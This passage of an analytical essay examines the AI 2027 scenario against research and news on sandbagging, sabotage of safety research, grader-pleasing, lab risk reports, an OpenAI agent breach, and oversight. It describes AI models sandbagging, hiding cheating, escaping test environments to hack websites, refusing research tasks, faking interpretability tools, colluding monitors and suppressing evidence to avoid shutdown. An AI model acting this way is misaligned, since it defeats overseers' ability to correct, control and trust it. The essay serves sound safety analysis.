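The starting estimate matters just as much. Someone who began at 5% would reach only about 36% on the same evidence, even with full independence. Two careful people at OpenBrain could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether Agent-4 is probably scheming.

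### How well detection works on real models

In the first experiments on sandbagging, researchers mostly told the model to do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two. In the 2024 paper that introduced the term, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it did, though it clearly knew the answers. In the other, researchers gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse with that information than without it, and wrote in its visible reasoning that it needed to underperform. These results establish that models can sandbag when researchers give them a reason to. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* later extended tests of this ability to machine-learning engineering.

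In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could catch a model trained to sandbag. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead investigators. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly and accused all three benign ones of sandbagging.

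The blue team had much the same experience with probes as OpenBrain's safety team. The probes correctly gave Cedar strongly elevated deception scores across many tests, but they also fired on a benign model's double negatives. The blue team noticed these false positives but could not correct for them. It had no good way to know that Cedar's scores were accurate, so in the end it did not rely on the probes.

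Adding noise exposed sandbagging less well than the scenario might suggest. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, Taylor and colleagues added noise to the models at many levels and divided the best score by the score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent from task to task. Even an honest model should improve somewhat, because the best of many noisy runs will often beat a single baseline by luck. Noise worked far better on models that had only been told to sandbag, typically doubling their scores. Agent-4 learned to sandbag in training without being told to, so the weaker result is probably more relevant.

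These averages allow a rough check on the invented factor of seven. If the ratios follow a bell curve with the spreads that Taylor and colleagues report (0.116 for sandbagged tasks and 0.076 for the others), a ratio above 1.1 would occur on about 48% of sandbagged tasks and 21% of the rest. Such a ratio would therefore be about 2.3 times as likely on a sandbagged task, and observing one would raise the estimate in the worked example from 27% to 46%, rather than to 72%. Agent-3 could get stronger evidence by testing many tasks, but only to the extent that the results are independent.

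Training was the most effective method. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team trained each suspect on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test question, which exposed Cedar. Later analysis found that the training restored full performance in both sandbaggers, although it sometimes also improved benign models, which led to false accusations.

OpenBrain probably couldn't use this method on Agent-4, because it requires correct solutions, and neither humans nor any trusted model has them for the alignment problems that Agent-4 chooses to sabotage. Oak is also a worrying precedent. It sandbagged only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did almost nothing to restore its performance on them. The blue team had no time to train it on the hacking challenges themselves and judged it benign. Agent-4 would be protected in the same way because it sandbags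 only where it matters.

Cedar and Oak never had to decide when to sandbag, because the red team had built the behavior in. A model that has to decide this for itself may leave traces of its reasoning, which would help investigators in a real case. However, Taylor and colleagues also note that such models might be harder to catch if they adapt to the investigation.

### Whether models sabotage safety research on their own

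The ability to sandbag endangers alignment research only if models use it. The most direct test of whether they do so without being asked is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute. They placed four models in a simulated version of Anthropic, as assistants on research into another AI or a copy of themselves. The tasks included making models less prone to self-preservation, changing a model's values and choosing a monitor to watch a model's traffic. Every task gave the assistant ways to do the job badly on purpose. In some versions the assistant worked alone, and in some the research would change or replace it.

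Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. The two newest Claude models often refused to take part, particularly when the research would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute directly to their own training. Refusal differs from sandbagging because the researchers know at once that the work hasn't been done. Still, these models evidently treat a research task differently depending on its purpose, which is one of the abilities Agent-4's plan requires.

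The result is reassuring about crude sabotage but much less so about a model like Agent-4, because a model that sabotages only when it is highly confident of getting away with it would probably have passed. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. For the Opus 4.5 version, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. On ordinary coding tasks, models could hardly tell Souly and colleagues' simulation from real use, but the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests. All four models also date from 2025, and Anthropic has since built considerably more capable ones.

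Other simulations did produce covert misbehavior. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described frontier models that, acting as agents in high-stakes simulations, secretly changed code or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened next. Mislabeling is quite close to research sabotage, since safety research relies heavily on models to label data. These case studies come from constructed scenarios, so they show that the behavior is possible but can't be used to estimate how common it is in ordinary work.

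A real training incident comes closer to sandbagging in the strict sense. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nobody had asked it to underperform, but it did so to hide its cheating, and there is no sign that it had any larger plan.

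Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-deployment audit would catch models that they had trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of two benign models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and Agent-4's strategy consists almost entirely of concealment.

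### Models that learn to please the grader

There is better evidence on how a model might acquire goals its developers didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the two agree, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned.

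Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training.

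A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late snapshot was much more sensitive to what it had learned the grader rewards. On coding style, where the documents assigned the grader and the users opposite preferences, the model also sided with the grader more often as training progressed, though the increase varied by test. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

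This supports much of the scenario's account of training, in which models learn to produce work that looks good wherever the grader can't tell whether it is good. It offers much less support for Agent-4's hidden long-term goal. A model that pursues only a high score has no reason to protect itself from alignment research, and will do whatever kind of research the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish this model from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, since both follow the grader as long as it has power over them. Their results fit Agent-3 at least as well as Agent-4. The results also come from models without safety training, so the rates shouldn't be taken as those of the public version of o3.

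### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published assessments of whether its models could do what Agent-4 does. The first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Anthropic, 2025), covered nine pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe. The first two pathways involve safety research. Diffuse sandbagging means doing somewhat worse across safety research in general, while targeted sabotage means undermining particular projects, as Agent-4 does. Both have remained on the list, which was down to eight pathways by 2026.

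Anthropic's reasons for thinking these pathways unlikely correspond fairly closely to what Agent-4 needs. In the pilot report, it argued that the models lack consistent dangerous goals and have little capacity for subtle reasoning about tests. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it added that the model has limited ability to reason without showing it, limited skill at long software tasks and few opportunities to collude with other copies. A model that sandbags could fail the ability tests on purpose, which is an obvious weakness in the arguments about ability. Anthropic addresses this problem in a separate section of the report.

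METR reviewed these reports with access to unpublished material. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, was more critical. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis, and METR's own confidence rested partly on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without serious trouble. METR also reviewed a revised version of Anthropic's report, shared in March.

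Weeks without visible trouble are decent evidence that a model isn't stealing its own weights or attacking its users' computers, but very weak evidence about sandbagging. Those weeks would have looked exactly the same if the model had been quietly doing mediocre work on a few alignment projects.

METR disagreed most sharply with a different claim in Anthropic's February Risk Report, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The objection bears indirectly on sabotage, since sandbagging by an AI matters more as the AI does more of the research.

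Anthropic published two later assessments, beginning in April 2026 with its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, the company corrected it to make clear that its red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. In August, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

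Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the August document, in which Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after safeguards. Anthropic divides this into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards. Agent-4's sandbagging would belong to the third part because it appears only on certain projects. Anthropic considers the expected harm from that part low, but is less confident about it than about the broad kind.

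Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they are poor at reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their visible reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic concedes that several of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. It would have called the risk very low based on its claims alone, but it settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty.

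Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic would probably catch a model that consciously sandbagged, at least over time. He is less sure about a model that underperforms because it lacks motivation, which he says clearly happens to some extent already. He doesn't think the effect is large enough yet to be a serious problem by itself, but he finds the argument overconfident. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as it thinks. In one evaluation, its models had unintended open internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

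### Honest but poor research

Anthropic's threat model covers harm that an AI causes on purpose. It explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, and Mowshowitz objects that this omits the kind of harm people have actually seen. He points to the failures at OpenAI in 2026, where the harm was mostly incidental and included corruption of the training pipeline. Such an accident can spoil safety research as thoroughly as deliberate sabotage could.

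The rival view is that alignment research by AI is more likely to fail because the research is bad than because the AI is holding back. For the research to fail this way, the AI only has to produce work that looks better than it is, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to please graders would do this. Direct tests for deliberate sabotage of safety research have found none so far.

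*AI 2027* itself contains a version of this view. Agent-3, which is biased toward looking good but isn't scheming, tests Agent-4's alignment without thinking very hard about whether its tests give humans an accurate picture. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that OpenBrain got into trouble partly by trusting Agent-3's research too much. Agent-3's poor research has already caused much of the damage by the time Agent-4 starts to sandbag.

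Honest errors are less concentrated than sabotage, but the difference is smaller than it seems. A defender of the sandbagging story could argue that honest errors are less dangerous because they would be scattered across projects, where a second team or a different model might find them, while a saboteur would concentrate its failures on the few projects that could expose it. But a model trained to satisfy a grader will make most of its uncorrected errors where the grader can't detect them. In alignment research, those are likely to be the hard, important questions that nobody knows how to check, so the errors would cluster in roughly the places a saboteur would choose.

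On present evidence, poor research is a more likely danger than sandbagging, and tests for sandbagging don't protect against it. Adding noise to a model can only reveal a better answer if the model was suppressing one, and a model that believes its flawed result is not. For the same reason, a deception probe should not detect anything. The only way to catch such errors is to check the research itself, which Shenoy and colleagues' auditors found hard even when they knew there was a 50% chance of sabotage.

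## Why the overseers in the stories keep the AI running

By the end of September 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team has described the warning signs about Agent-4 in an internal memo, but it has no proof that Agent-4 is scheming. The team asks the company's leaders to shelve Agent-4 while it runs more tests. It wants to bring back Agent-3 to design a transparent replacement, even a less capable one. The leaders are interested, but their Chinese rival DeepCent is only two months behind, and they worry that China would take the lead if only OpenBrain paused. They still haven't agreed to stop when a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times* in October.

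### The October vote

Besides the warning signs, the newspaper article reports that Agent-4 has extreme bioweapons and persuasion abilities and could automate most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House worries about misalignment, lost jobs, and OpenBrain becoming too powerful. It creates the Oversight Committee and considers replacing the CEO, but drops that idea when employees protest.

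The safety researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on Agent-4. They warn that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover, and they want all internal use stopped. Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. They think the US could slow down safely only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme to them. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while the project continues at almost full speed.

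The compromise relies on more training, and nobody in the scene points out that the safety team's model organisms had already suggested training wouldn't fix a scheming model. More training might only hide the problem, as it does in the race ending.

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down and reassess in the other. Two members changing sides would reverse either result. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, and they give that committee no extra evidence.

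Neither committee is willing to shut Agent-4 down on suspicion alone, but the one that slows down looks for proof. OpenBrain locks the copies' shared memory, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and shuts the model down only after the researchers catch isolated copies telling contradictory lies. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that this was enough evidence for OpenBrain's leaders and would have been far more than enough for most people.

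The opponents of a pause are right that it would erase OpenBrain's lead, which is gone by December. But they overlook a way to make up for the loss, one the committee could have found without a superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of five trailing US companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

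### What Agent-4 contributes

In AI 2027, the people who want to keep Agent-4 running don't want to lose to China and aren't convinced that anything is wrong. Those reasons are enough to win the vote in the race ending, and no earlier scene shows Agent-4 lobbying anyone.

Agent-4 helped create this situation by disguising its sandbagging, which is part of why the evidence is inconclusive, and by becoming so useful that the company would lose a lot by stopping it. But Agent-4 did not cause the executives' fear of China, which greatly raises the standard of proof for stopping it.

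A close race with China raises the probability of misalignment at which a committee member should vote to pause Agent-4. As an invented example, suppose a member thinks that a misaligned Agent-4 would have a 50% chance of taking over if left running, and that losing the race would be half as bad as a takeover. A pause would remove the risk of takeover but make losing the race 40 percentage points more likely. If a takeover counts as a loss of 1, pausing adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the expected loss, while continuing adds 0.5 times the probability that Agent-4 is misaligned. The member should vote to pause if that probability is above 40%. If there were no serious rival and a pause made losing only 5 points more likely, the threshold would be 5%.

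In the earlier worked example, the probe alarms raised the probability of scheming to 27%. On these numbers, that would justify stopping the AI if there were no rival, but not with DeepCent two months behind. An AI that wants to keep running can therefore gain by hiding evidence about itself or by making the rival look more dangerous. In October, Agent-4 only has to hide evidence, because the executives already consider DeepCent dangerous enough to justify keeping Agent-4 running.

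Human motives also drive much of what happens later in the race ending. By November, DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader, frightened by his own safety researchers, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public favors negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. A month earlier, the reason to continue was that the lead was too small to risk, but now the lead is too valuable to give up. If overseers find a reason to continue whether their lead shrinks or grows, an AI that wants to continue hardly needs to give them one.

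The slowdown ending is a useful comparison because the AI there is aligned. In February 2028, OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, offers the President three options: hold back and let China overtake the US, race hard, or make a deal. It mentions that racing could lead to nuclear war. The President consults his advisers and the committee, and chooses to race. Both countries then set up special economic zones where AIs can build a robot economy without the usual red tape, much as they do in the race ending. China's leaders also suspect that their own model is misaligned, but they can't slow down without falling further behind, so they pick an alignment method that everyone in the room thinks will probably work.

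This comparison suggests that Agent-5's lobbying in the race ending affects the decision to race less than it appears to. The comparison is weak evidence about real politicians, since both endings reflect the same authors' view of how governments behave. The misaligned AI still greatly changes what the humans get for racing. It also makes sure that the committee never sees the kind of evidence that would cause it to stop, whereas in the slowdown ending a committee of similar people sees such evidence and stops.

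If the overseers are already inclined to continue, the AI needs less skill at persuasion, which makes this part of the story easier to believe. Honest AI advice would then not be enough to prevent a race. A longer lead or a treaty that both sides could verify would do more to reduce how much evidence the overseers require before stopping.

### Two governments that switch Agent-4 off

In Veld's 2026 scenario, the US government is less hesitant, and the President orders Agent-4 shut down despite the ambiguous test results. The White House decides it can't let an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" keep operating. Officials see that if the US races ahead with a misaligned AI, the AI will win instead of either country.

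Veld assumes that the US government is somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, so the order isn't evidence that a real government would act this way. But the scenario also makes the decision easier in specific ways. Months earlier, a NeuroMorph model knowingly removed a safety check from hospital software, and four patients died. Congress responded by requiring companies to hand over their most advanced models for government testing. The official report on Agent-4 concludes that an adversarially misaligned model could probably protect its goals from further training, which rules out the CEO's compromise from *AI 2027*. Most importantly, the US has another strong model, Elara-3, which it lets Elaris keep running under strict controls while experts continue to test it.

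Chinese leaders draw a different conclusion from the published results. Their experts ask Deep-1, which is secretly working with Agent-4, to help interpret them, and it encourages their doubts. Most of the experts end up leaning toward the view that Agent-4 is, if anything, the better aligned model, and that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The leaders readily accept this because they already believed that the US wanted to dominate the world, so Deep-1 only has to raise doubts about the test results.

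Yet China freezes its copies of Agent-4 as well. Its leaders still worry about sabotage, and Deep-1 is now nearly as capable, so they lose little by being careful. The two governments believe opposite things about Agent-4, but both switch it off because they have a substitute. Neither switches off the model it depends on, which in China's case is the misaligned Deep-1. Agent-4 later acts on the same logic when it offers itself to countries with no comparable model of their own. In this scenario, how much the overseers would lose by switching off an AI predicts their decisions better than what they believe about it.

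### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

A real company, OpenAI, faced a related choice in 2026. In mid-July, AI agents it was testing left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that they had been looking for material to help them complete an internal test. Investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research later concluded that most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. This was serious misalignment, but nobody has shown that these models were scheming as Agent-4 does.

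OpenAI did slow down. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it added restrictions on its upcoming model Astra because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, added that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold until the company had more evidence of alignment.

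These decisions count against the idea that overseers won't stop while a rival is close. OpenAI paused some of its most important work even though it had strong competitors and no proof of scheming. CEO Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime." OpenBrain's executives kept Agent-4 running because nobody could prove that the alarms were real. One of OpenAI's new rules reverses that burden of proof. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security violation is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

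But stopping was much easier to justify at OpenAI. The agents had already attacked another company, so nobody could dismiss the evidence as an odd reading from a probe. The pause also lasted two weeks, whereas OpenBrain's safety team wanted to replace the company's best model with a weaker one. And the overall effect on research was limited. OpenAI found that, in the training workloads it analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. From OpenAI's figures, the total fell by only about 2%, though moving work to less dangerous models may well have reduced the risk.

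The pressure to compete also soon reappeared. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI began a phased release of Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after restricting it, and presented it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Better safeguards could justify that timing, so the release doesn't prove OpenAI gave in to competition. Later that month, the company held back its next model, GPT-6.1, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept delays, but it's unclear from its decisions so far whether it would give up its lead.

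Some people close to the work doubted that companies could resist the race on their own. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported that more than 1,000 tech employees had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. The executives in *AI 2027* also cite competition as a reason to race, but they can blame China. Coxon's complaint was partly about two American companies, which a single government could order to slow down together.

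### Government interventions in 2026

Public authorities mostly responded to the breach by asking questions. The White House was monitoring the incident by July 23 (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. If Hawley is right, the company hesitated when it mattered most, before the later pause. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) also describes the investigation by METR and Redwood Research as incomplete and limited in scope, so Congress had only a partial outside check on OpenAI's account.

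The same week, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) noted that even narrow attempts to regulate technology had repeatedly failed in Congress. This fits *AI 2027* quite well. In that scenario, Congress is angry and sends subpoenas, but the White House and the company still make the decision.

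The executive branch had acted much more forcefully before the breach. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order as part of what amounts to a licensing system, although the administration calls its testing framework voluntary.

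This is the best evidence against the idea that a government won't act against a leading American model during a race with China. The Commerce Department acted without waiting for a committee on which Anthropic's executives had votes. But nobody had shown that these models were scheming, and the withdrawal lasted only 19 days. It also applied to models that Anthropic was offering to customers, whereas Agent-4 works only inside OpenBrain. An order to withdraw a product would leave Agent-4 running, and the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using it for research.

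The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to the problem of internal oversight. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors could start work before the standards exist.

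The accord doesn't require anyone to stop a model, so it is closer to the CEO's compromise than to the safety team's request. Still, outside experts make the difference in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. They succeed because OpenBrain lets them question Agent-4's copies directly and because the committee has already slowed the project, which gives them time to ask follow-up questions.

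## Control over the evidence that overseers see

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee's vote to keep using Agent-4 leads to Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys internally in November 2027. Agent-5 learns from the company's Slack messages and emails, and Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that it can predict how the committee will react to a piece of evidence. It makes sure that evidence likely to make the committee stop never appears, and it quickly supplies whatever will earn it more trust and autonomy. They don't consider this persuasion especially hard, because the committee already believes that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since the vote, and China is close behind.

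Supplying favorable evidence is easier than suppressing unfavorable evidence, because a very capable AI can produce impressive results honestly. To suppress unfavorable evidence, Agent-5 has to anticipate every source of it. Agent-5 doesn't show the humans faked code because the risk of detection would be too high. They can still read all the real code, but they can't understand it without tools and explanations that come from Agent-5.

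### A tool that passes every test

Agent-5 gives the committee what amounts to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The evidence includes a fake interpretability tool, which supposedly reads what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are benign. Committee members can check whether the argument follows from the evidence, but they can't check the evidence itself. Because the tool passes whatever test they propose, anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

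Researchers can only score such a tool on models whose thoughts they already know, such as small models or ones with a planted flaw. Suppose they pick 300 of these at random and the tool is right about all of them. Standard statistics then gives 95% confidence that its error rate on models of that kind is below about 1%. This result doesn't cover Agent-5, which is a different kind of model and which the tool may contain a rule to recognize. A tool rigged in this way would pass all 300 tests, just as a sound one would, so someone who gave a 10% chance of rigging beforehand should still give 10% afterward.

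Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road with their own equipment. OpenBrain has no equivalent check, because it can't read Agent-5's thoughts in normal use without the tool. It could plant a bad goal in a copy of Agent-5 and see whether the tool reports it, but Agent-5 could anticipate this and build a tool that catches planted goals and misses Agent-5's own. A more promising check would be a second tool that people build without Agent-5's help. They would need to understand interpretability well enough to build it, and Agent-4 has kept its discoveries in that field from them.

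A gap between test cases and real ones can mislead overseers even when no AI intends it. Developers test their monitors on invented attacks because no real ones exist before deployment. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that a monitor's score depends heavily on how developers generate these attacks. A poor monitor could therefore get a good score without any tampering.

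### Monitors that the monitored model designed

OpenBrain keeps its monitoring system in place while it gives Agent-5 more freedom. The monitors are Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 also designed much of the system and is trying to sabotage it. Agent-3 and Agent-4 are more expensive to run than Agent-5, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a dumber AI, so Agent-2, the weakest of them, does most of the monitoring. OpenBrain could use the new techniques behind Agent-5 to build a cheaper and smarter Agent-3. But Agent-3 doesn't understand those techniques, and a monitor built by Agent-4 or Agent-5 would not be an independent check on Agent-5.

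Extra monitors help only if they miss different things. For example, if three hypothetical monitors each miss 30% of bad actions and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of bad actions. If one monitor colludes and another can't understand what it reads, the share missed rises back to 30%. And if Agent-5 knows which actions the last monitor misses, because it designed the system, it can take only those actions and avoid detection entirely.

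AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers already typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that such monitoring depends on. The last is that the monitor catches harm, and the paper lists collusion between monitor and model as one way this can fail. When researchers told models to try to evade monitors in AISI's simulations, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones.

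AI produces other safety evidence too. Automated graders read transcripts for signs of sabotage, as in the AISI study of simulated safety research, and an automated agent helped with the audit that caught three deliberately misaligned models at Anthropic. There is no good figure for the total share of safety evidence that AI produces. In both cases, humans designed the study and reviewed at least some of the AI's findings, so neither is close to a model writing its own safety case. The practical danger is that humans review a smaller share of the evidence as its volume grows. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

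### Two models that test each other

If humans can't check a powerful model, they might ask another company's powerful model to do it. In Veld's 2026 scenario, the President orders such a test of Agent-4 and Elara-3. The Department of Energy supervises, but the AIs do the actual testing. Both companies must hand over their models' complete memory banks and output logs. The department starts several copies of each model, isolates them so that they can't collude with their other copies, and lets the two models test each other for a week.

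The models run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise, and some that no human team could have designed unaided. They decode each other's memories, watch each other work on realistic tasks and use interpretability to look for intentional deception. Elara-3 has shown no warning signs as serious as Agent-4's, but the government has it tested too because it doesn't want to rely on an auditor that hasn't been tested.

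Elara-3 correctly grows more confident that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. But Agent-4 altered its logs before the tests began, removing the clearest evidence, including evidence of its part in its own theft. Agent-4 also draws attention to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's record. The human scientists face two competing accusations and find the result ambiguous.

Elara-3 accuses Agent-4 because Agent-4 is misaligned, and Agent-4 accuses Elara-3 to defend itself. The humans can learn little from these accusations, because they would probably hear the same two if Elara-3 were the misaligned model. They need evidence that they can check without trusting either model. The logs could have provided it if an outside body had stored its own copy from the start. Agent-4 helped run OpenBrain's security, so it could probably change any log that OpenBrain controlled.

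The procedure also depends on at least one of the models being honest. If both were misaligned, each could gain by clearing the other. Models collude in Veld's own plot, where Agent-4 and the Chinese model Deep-1 join forces soon after they meet. Isolation would prevent two models from negotiating a deal, but each might still work out that the other had the same reason to be lenient. A result that clears both models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Elara-3 is honest in this story partly because Veld assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*.

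### Questioning isolated copies

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the alignment team detects an AI's lies without needing an honest AI as a witness. After OpenBrain locks the shared memory, half a million copies of Agent-4 can message each other only in English. They have to keep up the lies that Agent-4 has already told, and many of them have to invent new lies to do so. Weaker models that are fast enough to read all the messages help the alignment team find these lies, which the team then uses to train a lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier lie detectors because they raised so many false alarms.

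The several dozen outside researchers have joined, which increases the project's alignment expertise fivefold and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team takes frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its interpretability research. Even without communicating, the versions all claim that the techniques are too complicated for humans and give explanations that nobody can follow.

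But the questioners are interpretability experts who ask many follow-up questions about the details. The versions have no shared story about those details and contradict each other. With help from the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and that its discoveries are not completely beyond human understanding. Agent-4 hid them so that it could align the next model to itself.

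Using versions from different weeks probably matters a lot. Two identical copies with the same memories might tell the same lie because they would reason the same way, but a version from two weeks ago can't know a cover story that Agent-4 made up last week.

The follow-up questions matter because honest versions would not agree perfectly either. Models make mistakes about their own work. Suppose, to invent some figures, that two honest versions agree on 95% of detailed questions. Two lying versions agree on 80%, since they are similar enough to make up similar answers. If the answers are independent:

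| Questions asked | Lying pairs | Honest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% contradict each other at least once | 40% contradict each other at least once |
| 100 | About 20 contradictions on average | About 5 contradictions on average |

Finding at least one contradiction in ten questions would multiply the odds of lying by only about 2.2. If researchers asked 100 questions and counted the contradictions, they would rarely confuse honest pairs with lying ones. To interpret the count, though, they have to know roughly how often honest versions disagree, which they could estimate by questioning versions of an older model about work that humans have already checked.

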